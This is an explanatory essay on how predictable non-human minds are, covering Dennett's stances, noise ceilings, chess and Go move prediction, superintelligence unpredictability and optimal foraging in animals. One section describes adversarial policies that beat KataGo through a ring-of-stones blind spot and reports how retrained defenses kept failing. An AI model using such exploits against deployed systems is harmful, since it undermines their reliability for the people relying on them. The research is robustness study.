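# How predictable are non-human minds, and when do analogies from human history fail?

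## What does it mean to predict a mind?

Predicting a mind means forecasting what a system that makes choices will do, based on what one knows about it and its situation. The system may be a person, an animal, a computer program or a whole society. Psychologists, economists, biologists and historians have all kept some record of how such forecasts turn out. Non-human minds are harder to predict. People can observe some of them, such as animals and artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Others, such as extraterrestrials or machines far more able than any person, are so far hypothetical, and anyone who forecasts their behavior has to reason from familiar cases. These cases often come from human history, as when a writer uses the meeting of two human societies to predict how a meeting between humans and aliens would go. In such an analogy, the familiar case is the source case, and the situation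 the writer wants to forecast is the target.

Whether a mind is predictable depends on what one tries to predict about it and how much one can observe.

### Four things to predict

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Dennett (1971) describes a mouse that can see a cat at one mousehole and cheese at another. It is easy to predict that the mouse's next act will be to go toward the cheese, but only because the situation leaves it one sensible thing to do.

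A forecast can also concern a rate, meaning how often an act occurs across many occasions or individuals. Dennett offers to bet that if someone asked a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than nine hundred would answer thirty-five. A few would mishear, be difficult, or misspeak, but Dennett can make the bet without knowing which ones.

One can also predict an outcome without predicting the movements that produce it. Suppose a mouse has learned to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar with its nose for food, and the experimenter then moves the bar an inch farther away. If the mouse had learned only a sequence of movements, it would now jab its nose into empty air. Like most people, Dennett expects it to take a fifth step. The prediction that the mouse will press the bar still holds, because the mouse adjusts its movements to reach it. Similarly, one can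 be sure that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without knowing any of the moves they will play.

Finally, one can forecast what a mind will not do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) defines this formally for an observer who has watched an agent in one environment and must predict what it will do when conditions change. The agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one act, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. The observer can rule out an act if it would be a mistake by the agent's own standards under every set of beliefs about the world that fits the agent's past behaviour. Weak predictability may be enough if the excluded act is the dangerous one. Dennett goes further, arguing that unless we can rule out a creature doing something "utterly stupid" given what it believes, we have no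 power to predict it at all.

### Baseline, explained variance and noise ceiling

Suppose an animal repeatedly comes to a fork and turns left 80% of the time. Someone who always guesses "left" is right 80% of the time, and a useful predictor must beat that baseline. A model that is right 82% of the time is therefore less impressive than it sounds. It makes 18 mistakes in every 100 turns instead of 20, which is only a tenth fewer.

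Counting hits is a crude way to keep score, because it treats a confident guess and a hesitant one alike. A finer method asks the forecaster for a probability and charges the squared distance from what happened. Write 1 for a left turn and 0 for a right turn. A forecaster who announces 0.8 every time pays 0.04 on each left turn and 0.64 on each right turn, which averages 0.16. This is the variance of the turns, the error that remains for someone who knows only the average. Explained variance, written R², is the share of it that a model removes:

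R² = 1 − (the model's mean squared error ÷ the variance)

An R² of 0 means the model does no better than always predicting the average, and an R² of 1 means every prediction is exact.

Few models can get near 1, however good they are. Suppose the observer can now see which wall the animal follows as it approaches the fork. On four approaches out of five it follows the left wall, and then it turns left 90% of the time. On the remaining approaches it follows the right wall and turns left only 40% of the time, so the overall rate is still 80%. With only this information, the best possible rule is to guess left after the left wall and right after the right wall, which is correct 84% of the time. The lowest attainable squared error is 0.12, so the highest attainable R² is 0.25. These limits are called the noise ceiling. The model that scored 82% covered half the distance between the 80% baseline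 and this ceiling, though it looked poor compared with perfect prediction. Many readers would consider an R² of 0.25 weak, but here it is the highest possible.

Neuroscientists need the idea because a neuron's firing rate varies even when they show the same image twice. As *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026) explains, an estimate of the ceiling lets a researcher tell a failing model from randomness that no model could remove. The same raw score can mean opposite things in different fields. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, note that 55% accuracy is a striking success if one is predicting whether a stock will rise from its past returns, and very bad if one is predicting the movement of the Earth from the positions of the sun and planets. They propose to measure a theory by its completeness:

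completeness = (baseline error − model error) ÷ (baseline error − best achievable error)

Fudenberg and colleagues asked people online to imitate a fair coin by writing strings of eight heads and tails, then tried to predict the eighth entry from the first seven. Always predicting a probability of one half gives an error of 0.25. The better of two published psychological models reduced this only to 0.2492. To find the lowest achievable error, the researchers recorded how often heads followed each of the 128 possible openings in part of the data, and used those frequencies to predict the rest. The error was 0.2441. People therefore imitate a coin well enough that nobody could predict the eighth entry from the first seven much better than chance, but the model achieved only 14% of the possible improvement.

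Fudenberg and colleagues tested cumulative prospect theory, a model in which people misjudge probabilities and treat losses differently from gains, on the cash values that 179 students had assigned to 50 lotteries. The theory's predictions had a mean squared error of 67.38, compared with 103.81 for a naive rule and 65.58 for the best achievable predictions. Although its error was far from zero, the theory was 95% complete, meaning that it achieved 95% of the possible improvement over the naive rule.

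Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, explains that researchers need a better model of the same information when theirs is far below the ceiling, but must measure something new to improve one that is already close to it. When Fudenberg and colleagues sorted their lottery subjects into three groups by their answers to five other lotteries, the best achievable error fell from 65.58 to 55.45. The ceiling therefore depends on both the mind and the information an observer has about it. Similarly, an observer who sees how a fruit fly walks up one arm of a Y-shaped maze can predict its next turn better than one who sees only its record of turns. Lebovich, Alisch and colleagues (2024), in *Spatiotemporal dynamics of locomotor decisions in Drosophila melanogaster*, report one fly that turned right 69% of the time when it had kept to the right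 along a certain stretch of the arm, but only 37% of the time when it had kept to the left.

Totals can be easier to predict than single acts. If the animal at the fork makes 1,000 independent turns, the expected number of lefts is 800, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 13. Roughly two runs in three will land between 787 and 813. A guess of 800 is therefore usually off by less than 2%, even though the guess about each single turn fails one time in five. Over 100,000 turns, the guess about the total would usually be off by less than 0.2%.

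This holds only while the turns are independent and the rate stays constant, and real animals do not quite meet these conditions. *Precise Quantification of Behavioral Individuality From 80 Million Decisions Across 183,000 Flies* (de Bivort, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) found that flies as a whole turn right 49.6% of the time, but that individuals have their own biases, with some turning right as little as 10% of the time and others as much as 90%. *Drift in individual behavioral phenotype as a strategy for unpredictable worlds* (Maloney, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tracked 252 flies for up to 30 days and found that each fly's preferred direction drifted over hours and days with no outside cue. If the rate in the worked case slipped from 80% to 75%, the forecast of 800 would miss by about 50, nearly four times the calculated margin.

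### Three stances toward one chess program

A score measures how good a forecast was, but doesn't provide a way to make one. Dennett distinguishes three ways of making a forecast, which he calls stances, and applies them all to a chess-playing computer. For example, a human opponent might have just attacked the computer's queen with a pawn.

From the physical stance, one predicts a chess computer's reply the way one would predict the path of a rock sliding down a slope. One starts with the machine's exact physical state and uses the laws of nature to trace the effects of the opponent's input through the circuits until the reply comes out. This requires no knowledge of chess. Dennett thinks that this would work in principle, unless somebody had built in a device that amplifies quantum randomness, but that in practice there would be too many variables to calculate. The physical stance is useful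 when things break. Only someone who looks at the machine's physical condition can foresee that it will not reply because it has flood water in it.

Predicting a chess computer's move from the design stance requires its program and the assumption that the machine runs it properly. Following the instructions step by step gives the exact move, whether or not it is a good one. A mistake in the code doesn't affect the prediction, because it is among the instructions being followed, but a burnt-out component does, because the machine then no longer works as designed. Complexity also limits this method. Dennett thought in 1971 that the best chess computers were already too complex for even their own designers to predict this way.

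That leaves the opponent with the intentional stance, which means treating the program as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. An opponent who knows the program's goals, the rules that bind it and the information it has can work out its most rational move. In a few seconds, and without studying how the program was built, the opponent can predict that it will move a threatened queen unless it has a better move.

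Dennett acknowledges that the intentional stance can fail in more ways than the other stances. The observer may be wrong about what the program wants or what information it has (perhaps it holds a record of this opponent's weakness for trading knights for bishops). There may be no single best move. If the queen has five good squares, the observer can predict that she will move but not where. The observer may also be worse at chess than the program. And a design flaw may make the program leave its queen to be captured, which an observer who assumes rationality could not predict. As an observer finds more such flaws, Dennett argues, intentional forecasts become cumbersome and indefinite, and the observer gradually returns to the design stance.

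Dennett thinks a forecaster need not decide whether the program really has beliefs, since the calculation is the same whether one speaks of the computer's beliefs or its "information-store". The decision to adopt the intentional stance is a practical one, and researchers now test by experiment whether it is useful for language models. However, a forecaster who adopts it assumes that the system is well designed and doesn't describe its mechanism, so a successful forecast doesn't show how the system works. Dennett points out that the bet on seven times five would succeed just as well for any Martians with whom we could converse. Even a long run of successful intentional forecasts is therefore little help in predicting where a system's competence will end.

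### The inside view and the outside view

With all three stances, we predict a system's behavior from how that particular system works or what its goals are. Forecasters call this the inside view. When they take the outside view, they set those details aside and look at what happened in similar cases, which they call the reference class.

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Kahneman describes how he came across the distinction. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year he asked each member to write down how long the rest would take. The answers clustered around two years, but the book took eight more. After collecting the estimates, Kahneman asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how other such teams had fared from the same stage. Fox recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the others had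 taken between seven and ten years. He also rated the present team a little below average. Until then, Fox had not connected this knowledge with his own estimate, which had been as hopeful as everyone else's.

Kahneman calls the accuracy of that outside view a fluke and defends the approach on more general grounds. The team had extrapolated from its first two chapters, which were easier than the rest, and no one could have foreseen the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic crises that delayed the work. Other teams' completion times already included the delays from their own troubles. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) describes a strong general tendency to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past.

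An analogy also draws on the past, but it usually argues from one or a few source cases to the target, whereas a reference class gives a rate. If Fox had remembered only one team, the group would have had a cautionary tale but no odds. A forecaster starts from the rate and may then adjust it for details of the case. For example, someone guessing a New York woman's height might start from the city's average and raise the guess on learning that her son plays centre for his school's basketball team. People also use "inside view" and "outside view" in looser senses than Kahneman's, which is the one that matters for predicting minds. EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* lists other senses, including the contrast between purely private judgment and judgment that takes other people's views into account, and mentions proposals to drop the terms altogether.

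His argument holds only if the forecaster has chosen the reference class properly. For a fly that turns left nine times in ten, the outside view puts the chance of a left turn close to 50% if the class is "fruit flies", but at 90% if the class is "this fly's earlier turns". A new kind of mind may have no obvious reference class.

### How a mind can be non-human

A mind can differ from ours in its origin, its goals, its senses and cognition, and its level of ability. Each difference mainly reduces the accuracy of a different kind of forecast.

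A mind's origin matters most when predicting from rates. A count of what earlier individuals did applies to the next one largely because a similar process produced them all. Some rates depend less on a shared origin. The mathematicians' answer to seven times five depends only on competence and a wish to get it right, but the proportion who mishear or become unruly depends on human ears and tempers. Origin also supports the intentional stance. Dennett imagines travellers who find a distant planet full of moving, multiplying things unlike people. If natural selection has been at work there, the travellers can assume that the creatures respond sensibly to local dangers and benefits, and can start to work out what they want. Dennett would add that such creatures do not normally desire their own destruction. If natural selection did not produce a mind, a forecaster needs some other reason to think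 that it does not desire its own destruction.

Forecasts of the outcome go wrong when a mind has unfamiliar goals. We expect the bar to go down because we assume the mouse wants food. If a chess program were built to lose, we would wrongly expect it to win, and the more skilful it was, the more reliably it would lose.

To predict what a creature will do next, one has to know how things appear to it. Dennett's example is a man who has learned to press the button under the longer of two pictures. If he is shown the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make equal lines look unequal, he will press the button under the line that looks longer to him. A forecaster who did not share his eyesight or know about it could not anticipate this. Dennett allows that creatures elsewhere might perceive by radar or cosmic radiation, and then a forecaster could know exactly what they wanted and still be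 wrong about what they would do next.

It is harder to rule out actions by a mind more capable than ours. We can expect it to avoid stupid actions, but we can't always tell which ones are stupid. When a strong chess program leaves its queen where a pawn can take it, for example, a weak player sees a blunder, but the move may be a sacrifice that forces checkmate.

A mind can differ from ours in some of these ways but not others. A chess program has an unfamiliar origin and may play far better than we do, but the rules of chess define its goal. A fruit fly evolved by natural selection, as we did, and cannot outwit us, but its senses are very unlike ours.

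## If the rules of a game are fully known, can a player's moves be predicted?

Chess removes most of the difficulties of predicting an unfamiliar mind. Everyone can see the whole board, the rules define every legal move, and both players want to win, so an observer needs no theory of what a player perceives or desires. The observer still does not know how well the player will choose. A more skilled player's moves are harder to predict, even though the result of the game is easier to predict.

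### Knowing the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, imagines the world chess champion Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G, and asks what it means to believe that Kasparov is the better player. Yudkowsky is a weak chess player, and he can only guess either man's next move by looking for the best move he can find himself, so he would make the same guess for both in any given position. His belief that Kasparov is better affects only his forecast of how the game will end. He puts more probability on the huge set of final positions in which Kasparov has won, and a loss or draw for Kasparov would count against that forecast.

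Like Dennett's forecast that the mouse will press the bar, this one depends on a goal, not the steps toward it. Yudkowsky compares it to being confident that a friend will get him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He needs to know that the friend wants to get him there, plans well enough and knows the city, but not which way the car will turn or even where the trip starts.

An observer facing a sufficiently intelligent program becomes less sure of its exact actions and more sure of their outcome. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many entries on AI safety, names this state of mind after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write a story about a human with amplified intelligence.

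Someone who can't predict a player's exact moves may still be able to predict who will win. Arbital shows this with a thought experiment about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, its human opponent writes down a probability for every legal option. An opponent with no idea which of 20 legal moves it will choose could give each one 5%. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those same probabilities. The opponent's forecast of the next move is identical for both programs, yet the opponent expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose, so that expectation contains information that the move probabilities don't. If Deep Blue plays a move that looked unlikely, it has probably found something the opponent missed, and the opponent's chances look worse, whereas an unlikely move from RandomBlue is probably just a bad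 one.

Some readers of Yudkowsky's essay thought he was making too much of this. One pointed out that we can forecast the temperature of a room with a thermostat set to 20°C without knowing when the heating will switch on. Another observed that a pinball ends up in the hole at the bottom of the machine whatever path it takes, with no intelligence involved. The thermostat is a fair example, and it shows that the pattern needs only a system that corrects its course toward a goal, and that such a system can be very simple. The pinball is different because, as a third reader replied, someone who knew the odds of every bounce could work out where the ball would end up, whereas someone who knew the odds of each of Kasparov's moves would also need to know that he is trying to win.

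Chess ratings put numbers on this confidence. The Elo system gives each player a rating and predicts the score from the difference D between them:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

In chess, a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half, so equally rated players each have an expected score of 0.5. A player rated 400 points higher than the opponent has an expected score of 0.91, which could mean 91 wins and 9 losses in 100 games, or 82 wins and 18 draws. A lead of 800 points gives 0.99. In *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling At Chess*, Regan (2024) puts a good club player at about 1600, a master at 2200, a world championship contender at 2800 and the chess program Stockfish 16 at 3544. Human and computer ratings come from different pools of opponents, so the gap between Stockfish and the contender is approximate. Taken at face value, it lets someone who barely knows how the pieces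 move forecast an expected score of about 0.986 for Stockfish.

### Can a weaker mind predict a stronger one's every move?

In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019) offers a proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a superintelligence, a system smarter than any person, even if they know its final goals. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, they could make the same decisions themselves. They would then be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition.

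Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's chess moves could play chess as well as it did, so its programmers lost the ability to predict its moves when they built a program that played better than they did. But this argument leaves several kinds of prediction possible.

One way to predict a player's moves is to run a copy of the player. A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, which uses chess as an example, asked whether a person could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper and arrive at its exact move. In principle they could, but it would take impossibly long. This is prediction from Dennett's design stance, and a computer makes it practical. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, and let them consult KataGo's own neural network while planning. When one of these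 programs estimated KataGo's replies from the network's output alone, it won 15% of its games against a version of KataGo that looked ahead only slightly. When it ran KataGo's full calculation for every reply, it won 88%. To predict a move correctly, a copy must receive the same inputs as the original, including any random numbers, and finish before the original does.

The proof also considers the person without their tools, and Arbital limits the principle to observers "without machine aid" and to games too complicated for perfect play. With a strong enough computer, a person can match or exceed Deep Blue's decisions, but that wouldn't guarantee a correct forecast, because a better player may prefer a different move. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained networks to imitate the choices of Leela Chess Zero, another top program. They note that the highest possible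 accuracy is well under 100%, because Leela's games against itself involve chance and many positions have several best moves.

Finally, the proof only rules out predicting every move correctly. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can beat guessing. When a world champion is in check and has only one legal move, a beginner can predict it. A predictor can also be right nearly all the time and still be a much weaker player. Someone who foresees 98% of a champion's moves and plays accordingly has a 0.98^40, or about 45%, chance of matching the champion throughout a 40-move game. More than half of their games would therefore contain at least one move the champion would not have made, and one such move can be enough to lose.

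The proof therefore shows that an unaided person can't foresee every decision of a system that decides better than they do, but it doesn't show how many they will mispredict or how far off those predictions will be.

### When good players have to be unpredictable

In some games, a player must be hard to predict even for an opponent of equal skill. The simplest is matching pennies, in which two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. If the coins match, the first player wins a penny from the second; if they differ, the second wins a penny from the first. Suppose the first player shows heads with probability p. A second player who always shows tails wins a share p of the rounds and loses the rest, for an average gain of 2p − 1 pennies per round, or a fifth of a penny if p is 0.6. The second player can exploit any value of p except 0.5, by always showing tails if p is higher and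 heads if it is lower.

In game theory, a mixed strategy is a rule for choosing at random with set probabilities. If both players in matching pennies choose heads or tails with equal probability, neither can do better by changing strategy alone, so their pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. An observer who knew both strategies completely could still predict each coin correctly only half the time, which is no better than guessing. Only the totals over many rounds would be predictable.

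Poker players bluff because opponents would fold to anyone who bet only with good cards. Suppose a player bets an amount equal to the pot. An opponent who calls risks one unit to win two, so calling and folding do equally well on average when a third of such bets are bluffs. An opponent who knows this rate still can't tell whether a particular bet is a bluff. Chess doesn't require such randomness in principle, because nothing is hidden and the players take turns. A winning move still wins when the opponent expects it. In practice, though, players vary their openings so that opponents can't prepare for them.

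In some games, rational players can't learn the probabilities of each other's moves, however long they play. Foster and Young (2001) proved this in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* for games like matching pennies, with the payoffs altered slightly at random and each player knowing only their own. Each player forecasts the other's next choice from past play and then picks the best reply. A rational player will randomize only if both options look exactly equally good, so even the smallest difference leads to a definite choice. If a player settles into definite choices, the opponent can learn the pattern and exploit it, which changes the opponent's behavior and makes the first player's forecast wrong. To escape this cycle, each player would have to randomize in the proportions that leave the other indifferent, but those depend on the other's payoffs, which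 the player doesn't know.

Foster and Young concluded that in certain games between perfectly rational players who learn only from each other's actions, no learning rule lets the players reliably predict each other's moves. For a positive fraction of the time, the probability that a player predicts for some action differs substantially from the real one. The theorem doesn't cover how well game theorists forecast real conflicts. An outsider who only watches doesn't create the same feedback, because the players aren't reacting to the outsider's forecasts.

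### How well can models predict human chess moves?

Human chess players are far from perfectly rational, and they have left records of an enormous number of games. Predicting their moves is a different task from finding the best ones. If a beginner is about to overlook a checkmate, for example, the move a chess engine recommends is not the one the beginner will play.

Regan's model for detecting cheating uses this gap. A chess engine first values every legal move at several depths of search, and the model then turns those values into probabilities. The probability of any other move is the best move's probability raised to a power, which grows rapidly with how much worse the move is. For example, if the best move has a probability of 0.5, a move with a power of 2 gets 0.25 and one with a power of 3 gets 0.125. Three numbers adjust the calculation to the player's rating: sensitivity to small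 differences in value, consistency in avoiding large mistakes, and how much the player is swayed by moves that look good only at shallow depth. Regan fitted these numbers to games played in person between 2010 and 2019. The model contains no other chess knowledge.

To detect cheating, Regan needs to predict totals more than single moves. The model predicts how often someone with a given rating should play the engine's first choice over a set of games, with a margin of error. A player who does so far more often than predicted may be getting help from a computer.

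The Maia programs are neural networks trained on human games to predict the exact move a player will make. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) describes the original Maia as nine separate models for players rated from 1100 to 1900. Its successor, Maia-2, is a single model that takes ratings as an input, so it can make different predictions for a novice and an expert in the same position. The objective, as *Playing Dumb* (2026) explains, is to match human play at a given level, including mistakes.

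Monroe and colleagues compared these programs with their own Maia-3 on 884,049 positions from fast games on the website Lichess. They left out the first ten moves of each game, which a model can memorize, and positions after a player had fallen below 30 seconds on the clock, when play becomes erratic. The original Maia predicted 51.6% of the moves and Maia-2 predicted 52.0%. Another program, Allie, which has more than four times as many parameters as Maia-3, predicted 55.9%, and Maia-3 predicted 57.1%. A middlegame position typically has about thirty legal moves, so Maia-3 does far better than random guessing, but it still gets more than two moves in five wrong.

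It is hard to say how much of that gap anyone could close. The counting method that Fudenberg and colleagues used for imitated coin flips won't work here, because most chess positions after the first few moves occur only once. The highest possible accuracy also depends on what information the model is given. Under the rules of chess, earlier moves are almost irrelevant to which move is best now, apart from details such as the right to castle, but they help to predict a person, who may be following a plan. Monroe and colleagues found that accuracy rose substantially when Maia-3 was given the previous seven positions, and that adding earlier ones brought no significant improvement. *Otter* (2026) reports an accuracy of 47.6% for a model given only the position and 55.2% for the full version, which also uses the game's history and timing.

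At the highest level, predicting a player's move becomes more like finding the best move. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, had Stockfish evaluate Maia-3's sixteen most likely moves and trained a small network to rerank them. For players rated above 3000 on Lichess, accuracy rose from 61.1% to 68.4%, with a small part of the gain coming from information about each player's style. The engine's evaluations helped most where Maia-3's top prediction was a tactical mistake that the player had avoided, which suggests that these players had calculated and not just recognized a pattern. Carlson also compared Go models with and without search. Search improved predictions for professionals but made practically no difference for amateurs.

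The chess result is based on only 105 verified human players. Before filtering, at least 76% of the data above a rating of 3000 came from computer accounts and accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules. Without the filtering, Carlson would mostly have measured how well one engine predicts another.

Knowing who is playing improves move predictions only modestly. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) reports that tuning Maia-2 to individual players raised its average accuracy by only 0.5%. Carlson cites earlier work that gained four to five percentage points, but it needed at least 5,000 games from each player, and 1,000 were too few. Other researchers have still identified players from their games with high accuracy, because a slight preference that barely helps predict one move can identify a player over hundreds of moves.

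The models are much better at ruling out moves than at predicting the one a player will choose. The player's move was among Maia-3's top sixteen in 99.9% of Carlson's cases between 2500 and 2800, and in 99.7% above 3000. In a position with thirty legal moves, an observer could therefore rule out nearly half and almost never be wrong.

### When the stronger player doesn't win

Yudkowsky's confidence that Kasparov will win depends on more than Kasparov's skill. Skill has to be able to affect the result, the starting position has to be fair, and a player who is better in general has to be better against this opponent too.

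Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that even a perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against a person who knows how to play properly. Greater intelligence doesn't help, and an observer who knows the perfect strategy can rule out every move that would lose the game for the perfect player.

A handicap can outweigh a large difference in skill. Few people would still bet on Kasparov if he had to play Mr. G without his queen, and the Elo formula would give the wrong forecast because it uses only ratings. In Go, the weaker player often receives extra stones at the start. KataGo is far stronger than any human in an even game, but the professional Shin Jin-seo beat it two games to one when he received a two-stone handicap.

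The third condition failed in a way that few people expected. Wang and colleagues trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo by playing against it repeatedly. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, after using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. But it loses to human amateurs, even though a 97% score implies a lead of about 600 points by the Elo formula, which should make it much stronger than any human.

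The program wins by letting KataGo form a large ring of connected stones. KataGo fails to detect that the group is in danger until it is too late to save it. Looking further ahead helped KataGo only partly, since the program still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. People can learn the trick as well. Kellin Pelrine, one of Wang's coauthors, used it to beat top programs without a computer's help, and according to a post in the Go forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, an ordinary club-level player also reported success.

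A rating puts all players on one scale, so it assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A will usually beat C. But the special program beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the special program, as in rock-paper-scissors. KataGo's record was good evidence of how it would do against opponents who try to play Go well, but poor evidence of how it would do against one that had searched for a weakness. When a player is fixed and anyone can copy it, an opponent can search as many times as it likes.

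KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defense and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The retrained KataGo never lost to the original attack, but a newly trained attacker beat its December 2023 version in 91% of games with a different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. That attacker did worse when KataGo searched more deeply. So did another attacker that used a new form of the ring attack. Its win rate fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo had sixteen times as much search, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organization FAR.AI. KataGo was retrained further, but another ring attack beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even at the higher search level.

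For the second defense, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The final version beat the attackers from all earlier rounds. A new attacker trained with less than 5% of the defender's training compute still won 81% of games at a moderate search level, but only 4% when the defender searched eight times as much. The third defense replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, to test whether the original design caused the weakness. The new program played at the level of top human professionals, but a retrained ring attack beat it 78% of the time.

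These defenses worked well against any fixed attack and made new attacks harder to find, but none held up against an opponent that could keep adapting. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a much wider range of attacks, or letting the defender keep learning while it is under attack so that the attacker has no fixed target.

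## How well can we predict what an animal will do?

Biologists who want to predict an animal's behavior often start from natural selection, because animals have no rulebook that defines their goal, as chess players do. For example, animals that fed efficiently left more offspring, so their descendants should feed efficiently too. This is a version of Dennett's intentional stance in which the goal comes from evolution, and it lets a biologist work out what an animal should do before observing it.

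### Which prey should a predator take?

Optimal foraging theory applies this reasoning to the search for food. Pyke (2019), in *Optimal Foraging Theory*, traces it to two articles from 1966. The theory assumes that selection has maximized an animal's fitness, its contribution to the next generation. Researchers can rarely measure how one meal changes fitness, so they use a stand-in called a currency, usually the rate of energy gain.

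Imagine a predator that meets prey one at a time and must either eat each item or keep looking. It can't search while it is handling food. Let E₁ be the energy in an item of the best prey type, h₁ the time needed to handle it, and λ₁ the number of such items the predator meets per second of searching. Each second of searching then brings in λ₁E₁ units of energy on average and leads to λ₁h₁ seconds of handling. A predator that eats only the best type therefore gains λ₁E₁ ÷ (1 + λ₁h₁) per second overall. It should add a poorer type only if that type yields more than this while the predator is handling it:

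E₂/h₂ > λ₁E₁ ÷ (1 + λ₁h₁)

Suppose the better prey holds 10 units of energy and the poorer prey 4, and each takes two seconds to handle. The poorer prey then yields 2 units per second of handling. If the predator meets a better item every two seconds of searching (λ₁ = 0.5), it can gain 2.5 units per second of searching and handling from better prey alone, so it should ignore the poorer prey. If it meets a better item only every ten seconds (λ₁ = 0.1), it gains 0.83 units per second and should take both. The predator should start taking the poorer prey when it meets better items less than once every three seconds of searching.

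The formula doesn't include the abundance of the poorer prey, so when better prey are common enough, the predator should ignore poorer prey however common they are. In the first case, eating poorer items that were as common as the better ones would lower its intake from 2.5 to 2.33. The theory also predicts that a predator will either always or never take a given prey type, which biologists call the zero-one rule.

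Krebs, Erichsen and colleagues (1977), in *Optimal prey selection in the Great Tit (Parus major)*, tested this with five captive birds and a moving belt that carried profitable and unprofitable pieces of mealworm. When food was scarce, the birds took both kinds. When profitable pieces were common, the birds ignored many of the unprofitable ones, no matter how many went by. But they became choosy gradually rather than in a single step, perhaps because they spent time sampling to find out what was available.

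Berec, Krivan and Berec (2003) followed up that experiment in *Are great tits (Parus major) really optimal foragers?*, presenting the two prey types in random order so that the birds couldn't anticipate the next item. The birds ate the more profitable prey in 95% of cases, but a forecaster who assumed that birds eat whatever they meet would have made the same prediction, so the real test was the poorer prey. When better prey were scarce enough that the birds should have taken everything, their behavior was statistically indistinguishable from always attacking in 77% of cases. When better prey were common enough that the birds should have refused the poorer type, their behavior differed from always attacking in 67% of cases, though they never gave up the poorer prey completely.

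The theory therefore predicted the direction of the change but not its size. The textbook chapter *Optimal Foraging* reaches a similar conclusion about the wider literature. It says the zero-one rule "doesn't work at all", but finds strong support for the predictions that animals rank prey by profitability and become choosier as food becomes more plentiful.

### Why moving prey are harder

Mussels suit the theory well because they can't run away. *The Effects of a Competitor on the Foraging Behaviour* describes a classic experiment in which shore crabs with an unlimited supply of mussels chose sizes close to the predicted best. As those sizes ran out, the crabs moved on to less and less valuable ones.

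Sih and Christensen reviewed the tests of diet theory in 2001. According to *Predators feeding on behaviourally responsive prey* (Lima, Mitchell and Roth, 2003), they found that the theory explained the basic features of many predators' diets, though perhaps not when the prey were mobile. *Increasing availability of palatable prey induces predator-dependence* (Hossie, Chan and Murray, 2021) reports the review's two explanations for why the theory might fail for mobile prey. First, researchers often time the handling of prey only after capture and leave out the chase. In the example above, four seconds of chasing would cut the better prey's yield from 5 units per second to 1.67, which would make it the poorer choice. Second, a predator's diet may depend more on which prey it manages to catch than on which it prefers.

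Hossie and colleagues offered dragonfly nymphs two kinds of tadpole. Leopard frog tadpoles taste better but are harder to catch than toad tadpoles, which contain defensive chemicals. The nymphs took disproportionately many toad tadpoles when the total number of tadpoles was low, and disproportionately many frog tadpoles when it was high. The proportions of the two kinds in the tank made no difference. A fixed ranking of prey by profitability would not have predicted this reversal.

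Prey can also react to a predator's choices. Lima and colleagues modeled prey that become more watchful the more often a predator attacks their type. If the predator concentrates on one type, that type soon becomes hard to catch, so the predator can do better by dividing its attacks between two types. As in matching pennies, the best choice depends on how the other side responds, and an all-or-nothing rule may no longer be best. The model shows that partial preferences can be efficient, but at the time nobody had the data to test it against real predators.

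### When should an animal leave a patch?

Food often comes in patches, such as a flower or a bush, that yield less the longer an animal feeds there. Leaving means spending time on the way to the next one. Let g(t) be the energy an animal has gained after time t in a patch, and T the travel time between patches. Its overall intake is then

R = g(t) ÷ (T + t)

and it is highest when the animal leaves at the moment the patch's current yield has dropped to R. Biologists call this the marginal value theorem.

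Okuyama (2020), in *State-dependent mortality can enhance behavioral unpredictability*, uses a simple gain curve, g(t) = 100t ÷ (25 + t), where t is the time an animal stays in a patch. The best stay is 50 units of time if travel between patches takes 100 units, and 100 if travel takes 400. Animals should therefore stay longer when the next patch is farther away, and Pyke describes aviary experiments in which birds did so.

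Exact leaving times are much harder to forecast. Nonacs (2001), in *State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem*, surveyed 26 studies that compared observed times with predicted ones, and 23 of them found a discrepancy. In 19 of these, the animals mostly stayed longer than predicted. Bluegill sunfish, for example, stayed between 4% and 157% longer on average. Some predictions did hold, as in a laboratory experiment where 11 of 12 starlings behaved as the theorem predicts.

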